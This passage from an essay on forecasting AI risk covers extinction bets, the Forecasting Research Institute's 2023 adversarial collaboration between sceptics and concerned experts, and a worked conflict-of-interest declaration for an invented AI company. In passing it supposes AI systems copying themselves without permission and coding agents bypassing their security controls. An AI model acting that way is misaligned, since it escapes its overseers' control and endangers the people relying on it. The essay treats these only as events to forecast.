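People who bet on whether AI will cause extinction have tried paying the worried side first, because that side couldn't use its winnings afterward. In 2017 the economist Bryan Caplan gave Eliezer Yudkowsky $100, and Yudkowsky agreed to pay back $200, adjusted for inflation, if AI hadn't ended the world by 2030. Yudkowsky therefore loses money if he is wrong. But for Caplan, the bet resembles a loan at about 5.5% a year above inflation. Someone who thought extinction quite likely might still make that loan, because they would have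 no use for the money if the world ended.

Bets on events that would come before extinction, such as an AI system copying itself without permission by a certain date, can reward accuracy. Forecasters could also earn points for predicting what another well-informed group will say about extinction. This method produces a score immediately, but it rewards forecasters for knowing other people's opinions, and both groups could be wrong.

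### Making opponents work together

In an adversarial collaboration, people who disagree investigate a question together. They keep their interests in the outcome, but the method relies on each side having a reason to point out what the other has left out, and on neither side controlling the result alone. California's SB 813 uses a similar idea by requiring the working groups that help develop its standards to include both AI safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies.

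In April and May 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute tried this with 22 people who disagreed about whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, defined as human extinction or a permanent collapse of civilisation. The 11 sceptics were nine superforecasters and two experts. The 11 concerned participants were all experts. Staff at Open Philanthropy, which paid for the project, and others in the effective altruism movement had recommended them.

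Over eight weeks, the participants read background material, made forecasts, argued online and held video calls. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median concerned participant 31. They looked for cruxes, which are questions whose answers would change their minds. Most were about events before 2030, so that the participants could learn who had been right.

| Median chance of an existential catastrophe by 2100 | Before | After |
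|---|---|---|
| Sceptics | 0.10% | 0.12% |
| Concerned participants | 25% | 20% |

The concerned group's estimate was 250 times the sceptics' at the start and still 167 times theirs at the end. The discussions may not have caused even the modest fall. Of the six concerned participants who lowered their estimates, three attributed the change to growing attention to AI risk from politicians and the public after OpenAI released GPT-4. The Institute had no comparison group of people who forecast without meeting their opponents.

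Misunderstanding doesn't seem to explain the gap, since each group could summarise the other's arguments well. Different expectations about the next few years explained little of the gap. One of the best cruxes was whether METR, then called ARC Evals, would find before 2030 that AI systems had dangerous abilities to act on their own. The Institute estimated that learning the answer would narrow the gap between a typical pair of opponents from 22.7 percentage points to 21.5.

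Even a very informative answer can increase disagreement. In the Institute's illustration, an event has a 20% chance of happening. If it happens, a concerned person's estimate falls from 25% to 6.2% and a sceptic's rises from 1% to 3.4%. If it doesn't, which is four times as likely, the concerned person's estimate rises to 29.7% and the sceptic's falls to 0.4%. They then disagree more than before, although both have responded sensibly to the evidence.

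The groups' forecasts were much closer for the next thousand years and a wider range of harms, including a large fall in population or well-being. The sceptics' median was 30% and the concerned group's was 40%. They disagreed more about how soon AI would far surpass humans, how often it would develop dangerous goals, how hard it would be to kill everyone and how well society would respond. These disagreements reflected different starting points. Sceptics thought the world usually changes slowly and distrusted long chains of theoretical argument. Concerned participants noted that the arrival of humans had often led to the extinction of less intelligent species.

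The project did not test how much anyone's interests contributed to these views. But both groups thought that learning whether their peers had changed their minds by 2030 would be highly informative. They may have wanted to follow people whose judgement they respected, or to avoid disagreeing with their friends. An adversarial collaboration can reveal missing arguments, but participants keep the same colleagues and funders.

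### A worked declaration

Authors who can't remove an interest can still declare it in a way that helps readers check their claims. Suppose a former employee of Tarn AI, an invented company, writes a report estimating a 10% chance that the company's coding agents will cause a serious security breach in 2027. The final column shows how much evidence supports including each part.

| Part | What the author writes | Evidence for including it |
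|---|---|---|
| Interest | I own shares in Tarn AI, where I worked until March 2026. A charity that campaigns for stricter AI rules paid me to write this report. | Mixed. Experiments show that disclosure can make advice more biased when advisers can't avoid the conflict, and more accurate when they can. |
| Direction | My shares give me a reason to understate the risk. The fee, and my hope of another, give me a reason to overstate it. I don't know which matters more. | Theory. Readers who don't know the direction of a possible bias can't correct for it. |
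| Size | The shares are worth $400,000, about a third of my savings. The fee was $60,000. | Survey evidence on trust, which fell only slightly more for a much larger payment. None on accuracy. |
| Control | Before I started, the charity gave up in writing any right to change or block the report. Tarn AI could remove trade secrets and cut two paragraphs. Restoring them would not change my estimate. | A survey found that a waiver raised economists' trust. Drug trials show that missing results can mislead readers. |
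| Claims that rest on trust | Readers can check Chapter 2 against public data. Chapter 3 describes an internal test that I saw but can't publish. Without it, my estimate would be 6%. | Reasoning only. It tells readers which claims to discount and how much depends on them. |
| What would change my mind | I would lower my estimate to 5% if an evaluator that Tarn AI neither chose nor paid repeated the test and found no problem. I would raise it to 20% if the agents bypassed their security controls in ordinary use. | Reasoning only. The adversarial collaboration suggests that near-term tests do little to settle disagreements about extinction, but this forecast covers a single year. |
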